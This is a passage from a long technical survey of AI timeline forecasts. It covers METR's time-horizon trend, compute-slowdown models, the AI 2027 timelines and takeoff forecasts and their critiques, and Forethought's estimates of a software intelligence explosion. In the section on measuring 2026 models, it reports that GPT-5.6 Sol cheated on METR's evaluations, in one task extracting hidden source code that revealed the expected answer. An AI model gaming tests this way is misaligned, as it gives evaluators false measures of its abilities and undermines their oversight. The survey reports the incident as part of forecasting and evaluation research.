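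The objection about superhuman AI is largely correct. In GATE, more training is useful mainly because it lets AI do more human tasks, so the planner stops training once AI can do them all. Epoch concedes that the model probably predicts poorly near and after that point. The omission of experiments is harder to assess. A budget in dollars could pay for both researchers and computation, but Epoch's starting figure of $5 billion covers only salaries.

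Potlogea and Ho reply that GATE is criticised from both directions. It leaves out robotics, slow adoption and market power, which would reduce growth, as well as faster AI research and progress in other technologies, which would increase it. This is a fair defence of the general finding that automation could greatly accelerate growth. It is a weaker defence of how GATE treats software, because most of the omissions there delay full automation. Including AI researchers, a higher ceiling and the progress made since 2020 would bring the date forward, although adding a limit on experiments would offset part of the difference. GATE also uses the same S for training and for running AI. A single number does not capture how savings vary with scale, a limitation acknowledged in the appendix.

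## Task-length extrapolation in 2025, with software progress inside the trend

In March 2025, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR published a forecasting method that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, plots it against the systems' release dates, and extends the line. The method has no equation for software and needs no estimate of training requirements.

### How METR measures a time horizon

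METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the answers automatically. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. AI agents then attempt each task several times. For each agent, METR fits a curve relating the probability of success, p, to the task's length for a person, t:

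log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

The 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b), the task length at which p is one half. It measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the agent can do every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

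The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon is much shorter but doubles at almost the same pace, every 213 days compared with 212 for the 50% horizon, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

Progress since 2024 looks faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend:

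| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend steepened mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

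The latest revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth each year, compared with 3.6-fold on the trend since 2019.

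### What the extended line assumes

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. They projected with 80% confidence that AI would reach this task length between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, it would do so as early as 2027.

Neither date uses an estimate of software progress, but both depend on it. Suppose the horizon depends on effective compute, and each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens it by gamma percent. Then:

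growth rate of horizon = gamma × (growth rate of training computation + growth rate of S)

A straight line on METR's plot means that the left side of the equation is constant. Unless gamma changes, the two growth rates on the right must always add up to the same total, which in practice means that software and computation both keep growing at their past rates. The AI 2027 forecasts start from this trend, and the AI Futures Model uses it for calibration, so the assumption can carry over to both.

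### Software that depends on experiments

Computation is the more obviously vulnerable of the two trends, since spending on it cannot multiply every year indefinitely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a slowdown would do to the horizon if software progress itself needs computation. Their law, with S in place of the paper's A, is:

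dS/dt proportional to S^(1 − beta) × E^lambda

This is the usual growth law, but the only research input is E, the compute used for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues chose this input because a shortage of compute could plausibly limit research, and because it simplifies the mathematics. The choice also rules out software-only acceleration, since adding researchers, human or AI, doesn't speed up progress in the model. They say the model applies only until such acceleration begins, if it ever does.

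If experiment computation grows at a constant rate, software settles at the long-run rate that the growth law gives for any research input:

growth rate of S = (lambda / beta) × growth rate of E

A slowdown in computation therefore affects the horizon twice, once through smaller training runs and again through slower software. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a lab's research computation, the two effects combine into:

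growth rate of horizon = gamma × (1 + lambda / beta) × growth rate of research computation

Halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the horizon. The forecast does not need separate values for gamma, lambda and beta, because dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth gives the whole multiplier.

The straight-line trend is also consistent with software improving on a fixed timetable, so the link between software progress and experiments is an assumption.

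Software would also take time to slow down. If g is the growth rate of S, the law implies:

growth rate of g = lambda × (growth rate of E) − beta × g

Near the long-run rate, the remaining gap therefore halves about every ln 2 / (lambda × growth rate of E) years. If E grows at a continuous 130% a year, as in Ho and Whitfill's example of an AI lab, the gap halves every six months with lambda at 1 and every 16 months with lambda at 0.4. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this transition, which they say takes months. But it takes twice as long once the growth of computation has halved. With a low lambda, software could improve faster than the formula predicts for several years, making the delays somewhat shorter than the paper finds.

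### An example with and without the link

Suppose training computation, experiment computation and software efficiency all triple every year, and gamma is 0.5. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year and the horizon threefold, which is close to METR's long-run trend. A forecaster wants to know how long the horizon will take to grow from five hours to one month.

| Growth of computation | METR's line extended | Software continues regardless | Software tied to computation |
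|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 3.2 years | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.7-fold a year (half the continuous rate) | 3.2 years | 4.3 years | 6.4 years |
| None | 3.2 years | 6.4 years | No date |

In the middle row, the slowdown causes a delay of about one year if software keeps tripling and more than three years if software slows as well. The assumption about software therefore matters more here than the direct effect of smaller training runs. In the bottom row, the horizon stops growing altogether under the steady-state formula, although under the full law software would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

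### The OpenAI scenario

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research computation from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information, and assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Projected computation grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows. After 2030, they assumed growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate.

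If growth in computation slows, one-month tasks at 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. One-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only about two years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has further to go when growth slows.

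Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. The longest delays are the least certain because they depend on extending a single projected year's growth rate far beyond 2030.

#### Adding researchers

An appendix adds human researchers, L, so that research input becomes E^(1 − alpha) × L^alpha. The model's result stays the same if the growth of a lab's staff slows in line with the growth of its computation. It is plausible that the two would slow together, because the same investment pays for both.

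If staff instead keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computation reduces horizon growth by about 45% rather than 50%. The paper uses an alpha of 0.67 and a lambda / beta of 0.95, and attributes both to Ho and Whitfill. But Ho and Whitfill's example gives the two-thirds weight to computation, not labour, so the paper's appendix may have the weights reversed. Swapping them hardly affects the result. With computation growing at a continuous 130% a year, the reduction is 43% with the paper's weights and 47% with the weights swapped.

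The small effect depends on labour growing at the pace of human hiring. If AI systems could do the research, labour could grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year. The main dispute about software-only growth is whether that would make up for scarce computation.

### Is the horizon log-linear in effective compute?

The forecast also requires gamma to stay constant, so that every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same training methods, so compute varies while software efficiency stays fixed.

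A single slope for both families explains 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, after allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks. Correcting for how efficiently each model split its computation between size and data raises this to 95%. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the computation makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The evidence is thin because it covers two families and the paper infers most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. The line flattens slightly at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues let gamma fall as computation grows, the fit improves to 97% and the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. If the flattening is real, their main results understate the delays.

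The slope can also be used to estimate software progress. Dividing the growth of the horizon by gamma gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of training compute leaves the growth due to software. This comes to 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, although the 3.5-fold figure also includes post-training. The 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the method cannot distinguish a threefold rate from the tenfold rate that Anson Ho now considers most likely.

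A more basic problem is that doubling the horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

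This does not overturn the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's general ability directly and rescaled it, the results nearly matched METR's published horizons. But they see no reason for the roughly linear relationship to continue beyond the task lengths already measured. A one-month horizon could take much more or much less effective compute than a constant gamma implies. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*, that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size.

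### Why progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of AI ability, including METR's horizon. Three of the four show acceleration. The exception is a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. On the other three, a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fits best. That trend starts with a one-off jump and then grows two to three times as fast.

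Reasoning models brought several changes at once, including more computation when the model is used and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast trend comes from scaling up reinforcement learning and will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. Raising it from 1% of a training budget to 10% adds little to the total cost, but once it makes up half the budget, it cannot grow much faster than the budget itself.

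*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives some evidence against a simple version of this account. Greenblatt had thought that large increases in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress sped up, with a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024, but there were no very large jumps. The 3.6-month doubling time in the November 2026 revision also shows no return to the seven-month trend so far, although the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

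AI's own contribution to research is another possible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing research. Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

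The two explanations imply opposite errors in the compute-slowdown model. If a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning lengthened horizons, extrapolating from past data overstates how much future compute will achieve. But if AI labour is already speeding up research, the model omits a fast-growing input and predicts delays that are too long.

If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in late 2025, it would reach one month in the second half of 2027. That is before growth in computation slows in the OpenAI scenario, so the four-year delay at 50% reliability would disappear. The slower trend, which puts one-month tasks in 2029, would put a one-week (40-hour) horizon in late 2027 or 2028, but GPT-6 Astra had roughly reached it by November 2026. This early arrival is only weak evidence on whether software progress depends on computation, because the projected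 slowdown has not begun.

### Measuring the models of 2026

Estimates of the time horizon became much less precise in 2026, as models began to solve nearly all of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated how long the rest would take.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's David Rein also warned that the estimate was very noisy, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. From May, METR warned that its existing tasks could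 not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

With so few tasks left to separate the best models, small decisions in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting correction that reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. According to *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), METR detected more cheating in that model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts.

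The doubling time seems more robust than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

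Longer tasks can restore some precision, but they do not show how well the trend applies to work that software cannot score. The November revision included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

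The gap also appears in ordinary work at AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons inferred from the same models' scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap is expected, because METR has always described its tasks as cleaner than real jobs. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, forecasters will need a separate growth rate for real work, not just a constant adjustment to METR's trend.

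## The AI 2027 forecasts in April 2025, with a progress multiplier

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The timelines forecast behind the scenario estimates when AI will take over coding, and the takeoff forecast estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. Both forecasts use a progress multiplier instead of an equation for software efficiency. The multiplier is how many times faster software research goes with AI help than without it.

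### Extending METR's trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its computation. The system does not have to be good at deciding what to research.

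Time-horizon extension, the simpler of the forecasters' two methods, starts from METR's trend. The two forecasters disagree mainly about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

| Input (median) | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
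| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that their pace stays the same | 45% | 50% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months |
| Progress multiplier of a superhuman coder | 8.5 | 5.5 |

The doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and its figure of 3.5 months for 2024 onwards. Lifland sets the requirement as high as ten years because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work and the people METR timed were not the best experts. His 80% interval runs from one month to 1,200 years.

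With a working year of 2,000 hours, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings. These take 73 months at a constant pace, or 37 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

### How AI help shortens the forecast

Those figures assume that AI progress continues at its 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic attribute half of that progress to computation and half to software, and let AI speed up only the software half. If m is the progress multiplier, then:

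overall pace of progress = (1 + m) / 2

In Lifland's median case, m rises exponentially from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, so the overall pace rises from 1.05 to 4.75 times that of 2024. Adding the four months for speed and cost, and averaging the pace over the whole distance, gives:

| Growth of the time horizon | At the 2024 pace | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 77 months | 40 months |
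| Each doubling 10% shorter | 41 months | 21 months |

AI help therefore cuts the wait almost in half. Lifland and Jurkovic also subtract about a month because companies have better models than they have released. Counting from April 2025, this gives July 2028 with a constant doubling time and December 2026 with doublings that get faster. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports nearly the same dates for the original model with median parameters, September 2028 and January 2027, so assuming faster doublings moves the date 20 months earlier. When the simulation draws every input from its range, Lifland's median is August 2027.

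### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gives more weight to the second method. It starts with a forecast of when AI will score about as well as the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and the work of a real company. The forecasters state each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and AI help shortens the total in the same way as before.

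| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed the second set of estimates. Its gaps add up to about 75 months, compared with Lifland's 43. Its median date is 2032, compared with late 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* reports that FutureSearch's forecasters settled on 2033 after adjusting for factors outside the model.

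Most of these gap estimates are judgements about systems that do not exist yet. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people who forecast this way tend to find new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. Lifland adds 5.5 months for this in the last row, which is a small allowance if the objection is right.

This method also depends heavily on AI speeding up research. When the pseudonymous physicist titotal ran Lifland's original version without that speed-up in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the median was about four years later.

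### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, start with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assume that training computation stops growing. They define three further milestones:

- A **superhuman AI researcher** does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the choice of experiments, but faster and in many copies.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is twice as far above the best researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher, measured on a logarithmic scale.
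- **Artificial superintelligence** has a similar lead over the best professionals in every kind of cognitive work.

The AI 2027 forecasts estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips. They then assign a progress multiplier to each milestone, let it rise exponentially between milestones, and divide the human time by it.

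For the first gap, they give a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise, people alone would need a median of four years. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25, so if x is the share of the gap already covered:

m = 5 × 5^x

Each small part of the four years shrinks by the multiplier at that point. Adding up the parts gives:

calendar time = 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 = 0.40 years

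Research therefore goes, on average, ten times as fast as it would without AI. Including the 15% chance that there is no gap lowers the median to 0.34 years. The published simulation gives 0.3 years, or a little under four months. The same calculation for the other gaps also matches the published results.

| Gap | People alone | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years |
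| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

With the progress multiplier, a total of 118 years of human research takes about ten months. The full simulation gives a median of roughly a year, but its 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Much of that range comes from the last gap, where the estimate of human research time runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

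The times given for human researchers are also ambiguous. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the human workforce as fixed, but the detailed definition they refer to assumes that it keeps growing on trend. A growing workforce would finish 95 years of research much sooner than a fixed one.

#### Where the multipliers come from

The multipliers are based on guesses and small surveys. A superhuman coder might make coding 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore multiply several smaller gains together. For example, they guess that a lab could speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3 by concentrating its computation on the most valuable project, and by a factor of 1.2 to 2 by wasting less of it. The product of all the gains is 5.8, which they lower to 5.

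The same method gives a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject this as too high and choose 25, because two calculations based on surveys give 24 and 26. One of these starts with human researchers who work 30 times as fast, so they have a thirtieth of the computation for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess from informal polls that every tenfold cut in computation reduces the pace of research to 40% of its previous level, which leaves a speed-up of about seven. They multiply this by 3 for having more workers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then roughly halve the result because copies of one system share the same blind spots.

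For the next milestone, AI 2027 uses its own survey of eight current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the research taste of its best researcher instead of its median one. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Two such improvements multiply progress by about ten, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

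The shortage of compute for experiments therefore affects this forecast only through the multipliers. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the forecast for compressing well over a century of work in this way. Under Amdahl's law, the steps nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole process. If a step takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot shorten it, research seemingly cannot go more than ten times as fast.

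Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AI could also choose better experiments, so the lab would need fewer of them. If each experiment taught researchers twice as much, progress would double even if no step went any faster. This answers the simple form of the objection well, but it makes the largest multipliers depend on research taste far beyond the human range, and the evidence for such taste is mostly extrapolated from differences between people.

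### Inferring r from a single gap

The second and third human times, 19 and 95 years, come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of cumulative research doubles the value of AI's research work r times. This r is similar to Davidson's, but it measures gains in how much AI contributes to research, while the r in the growth law measures gains in software efficiency.

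They had no data from which to estimate this r, so they worked backwards from the first gap. They assume that it takes ten years of research, at the 2025 level of effort, to produce an AI equal to the company's median researcher. Based on their estimate for the first gap, they assume five more years to match the best researcher. Cumulative research then grows from 10 years to 15, which is 0.58 doublings. They take the improvement from median to best to be worth about a fivefold increase in progress, or 2.3 doublings. Therefore:

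r = 2.3 / 0.58 = 4

If those five years were ten, r would be 2.3, so a guess about a single gap largely determines the returns for the rest of the takeoff.

The next gap is by definition twice as large, so it needs twice as many doublings of cumulative research. Cumulative research has to grow from 15 years to 15 × 1.5², or about 34 years, and the difference is the 19 years.

An r of 4 is high compared with Davidson's estimates of 2 in his earlier work and 1.2 more recently. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Davidson mostly measures savings on abilities AI already had, and that r would be higher if the estimate gave full weight to new abilities, which older algorithms might never have reached. This is a reasonable argument for a value above Davidson's, but it does not establish a value of 4.

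AI Futures Project later calculated that each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Under the growth law with lambda at 1, this ratio is 2^(1/r − 1), so an r of 4 would give about 0.6. The published multipliers imply slower acceleration. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the multiplier rise tenfold between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, whereas an r of 4 would make it rise 25-fold. A tenfold rise corresponds to an r of about 2.8 and a ratio of 0.64.

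The takeoff forecast sets no ceiling on software efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that the multiplier must level off somewhere, but they did little work to estimate where, because their scenario would be much the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000 instead of reaching a million by 2035. They consider GATE's ceiling of 10^4 far too low.

### A speed-up that never wears off

The progress multiplier was designed to leave out the effect of easy ideas running out. The takeoff forecast included that effect separately, in the human times, which got longer from one gap to the next. The timelines forecast did not include it, because it measured the distance to a superhuman coder in months of 2024 progress and assumed that every such month was equally hard to achieve.

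The AI Futures Project acknowledged in December 2025 that if AI made research twice as fast and stayed at that level, its original model would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. The forecasters had not noticed this assumption.

The growth law gives a very different answer. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year without AI help because human research effort keeps growing, with lambda at 1 and beta at 0.8. AI then doubles research input, and the input stays at twice what it would have been. Starting from S = 1, software efficiency after t years is:

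S = (2 × 3^(0.8t) − 1)^1.25

| Years | No AI help | Growth rate doubled for ever | Growth law with doubled input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 19 |
| 5 | 243 | 59,000 | 570 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 3.5 billion | 140,000 |

Under the growth law, software at first improves twice as fast. After one year its growth rate is only 26% above normal, and after two years only 9%, because researchers use up the easier improvements sooner. The lasting lead is a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4, equal to nine and a half months of ordinary progress.

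In the actual forecast, the multiplier keeps rising past 2 and the period is only a few years, so the error is smaller than the bottom row suggests, though still large. In an update dated May 2025, Lifland added diminishing returns, modelled as in Davidson's takeoff model. This delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder more than any other change in the update.

| Change in May 2025 | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
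|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | +13 months | +8 months |
| Faster doublings may begin only at longer horizons | +5 months | −1 month |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 months | +2 months |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 month | −3 months |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | 0 | +4 months |
| New schedule for growth in computation | 0 | +2 months |
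| Uncertainty about how much faster doublings get | +1 month | +1 month |

The medians moved to February 2029 with the first method and March 2030 with the second. Changing the split between computation and software by five percentage points made little difference.

In early 2024, Lifland had tried another way to model ideas getting harder to find. *Pseudocode for the model* describes this prototype, in which research teams choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. A team with better taste compares more of them and runs the one with the largest expected gain for the time it takes. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the approach was promising but had no time to develop it for AI 2027.

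### Criticism of the curves and the code

The review by titotal, published in June 2025, is the most detailed outside criticism of the timelines forecast. Its main target is the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all later doublings together take a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + ... = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal describes a test in which a Reddit user shortened the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

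On the page he wrote with Jurkovic, Lifland partly answers this by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of faster doublings, because the argument for them is stronger at long horizons. This makes the nanosecond case less damaging, but the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The original model treated that 10% as certain.

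METR's data don't determine the shape of the time-horizon curve. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to the data, each with three parameters, and found almost no difference in fit. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Another comparison used six curves, each with some argument for it. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder arrives as early as 2026 or never.

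titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025. It implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of AI help, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up to software research was 3% to 30%. The cause was an error in the code. The multiplier should have started from 1, meaning no AI help, with only the part above 1 growing exponentially. The code instead applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier. In the past it therefore fell below 1, as if AI had been slowing research down, and on the way to the superhuman coder it was too high. Halfway there, it was 3.06 instead of 1.87.

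In Lifland's median case, correcting this lengthens the wait from about 40 to 50 months with a constant doubling time, and from 21 to 27 with faster doublings. Across the whole simulation, it delays the median by about nine months.

Two further criticisms concern how the work was presented. The forecasters describe fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation does not use the result. Each forecaster instead chose a date by judgement, and titotal found that Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the 80% interval of the fitted curve. The scenario also includes a graph of the time horizon in which each doubling gets 15% easier, while the model uses 10%. Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the graph, and later agreed that the graph did not represent the model's typical results.

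### The replies and the corrected dates

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* disagrees with most of the critique. The forecasters acknowledge the coding error and accept the criticism of how they combined RE-Bench with the time-horizon calculation, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They also concede that their published case for faster-than-exponential growth was underdeveloped, but they now think they should have given such growth a probability above 45%.

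The AI 2027 forecasts argue that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, since METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. If effective compute is finite when such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially with effective compute. The forecasts also argue that tasks that would take people 1,000 and 2,000 years probably need similar skills, so later doublings of the horizon should be easier.

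This is a plausible reason to expect faster doublings eventually. But the early 2027 date depends on assuming that doublings have already started to get faster and that each takes 10% less time than the last, which this reason does not establish.

Reviewers titotal and Peter Johnson prompted several corrections to the model, and the forecasters added a few of their own. Together, these corrections moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The median moved 27 months without any new evidence about AI, which is more than the 20 months between the two curves in the original model.

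titotal concludes that nobody should base life decisions on such models. AI Futures Project replies that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Lifland's own forecast gives both sides some support. In April 2025, Lifland put the superhuman coder in 2030, later than either model did, partly to allow for unknown mistakes. The corrected medians moved towards that date.

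## Software-only growth models in 2025, and the dispute over compute bottlenecks

AI 2027 relies mostly on judgement about how fast AI could improve with a fixed stock of chips. Two reports from the research organisation Forethought, both co-written by Davidson, start instead from data on past research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort to judge whether r exceeds 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) simulates progress after AI takes over all the research.

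### Is r above 1?

In the March report, Forethought relies mainly on Erdil and colleagues' estimates of r, which run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for logic solvers. It also makes a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. The typical class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4.

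These estimates cover efficiency only. Forethought thinks that r could be up to twice as high once it includes post-training, and up to twice as high again once it includes new abilities, so its best guess is 1 to 4. It then halves this range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments and AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not. The geometric midpoint of the final range is 1, so neither outcome is more likely on this estimate alone.

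Progress could be fast even if it slows down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software efficiency would rise 32-fold in 300 days.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

The August report starts from Erdil and colleagues' median for image recognition and adjusts it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
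| Starting value | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable systems (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware to design new algorithms for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its ceiling by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

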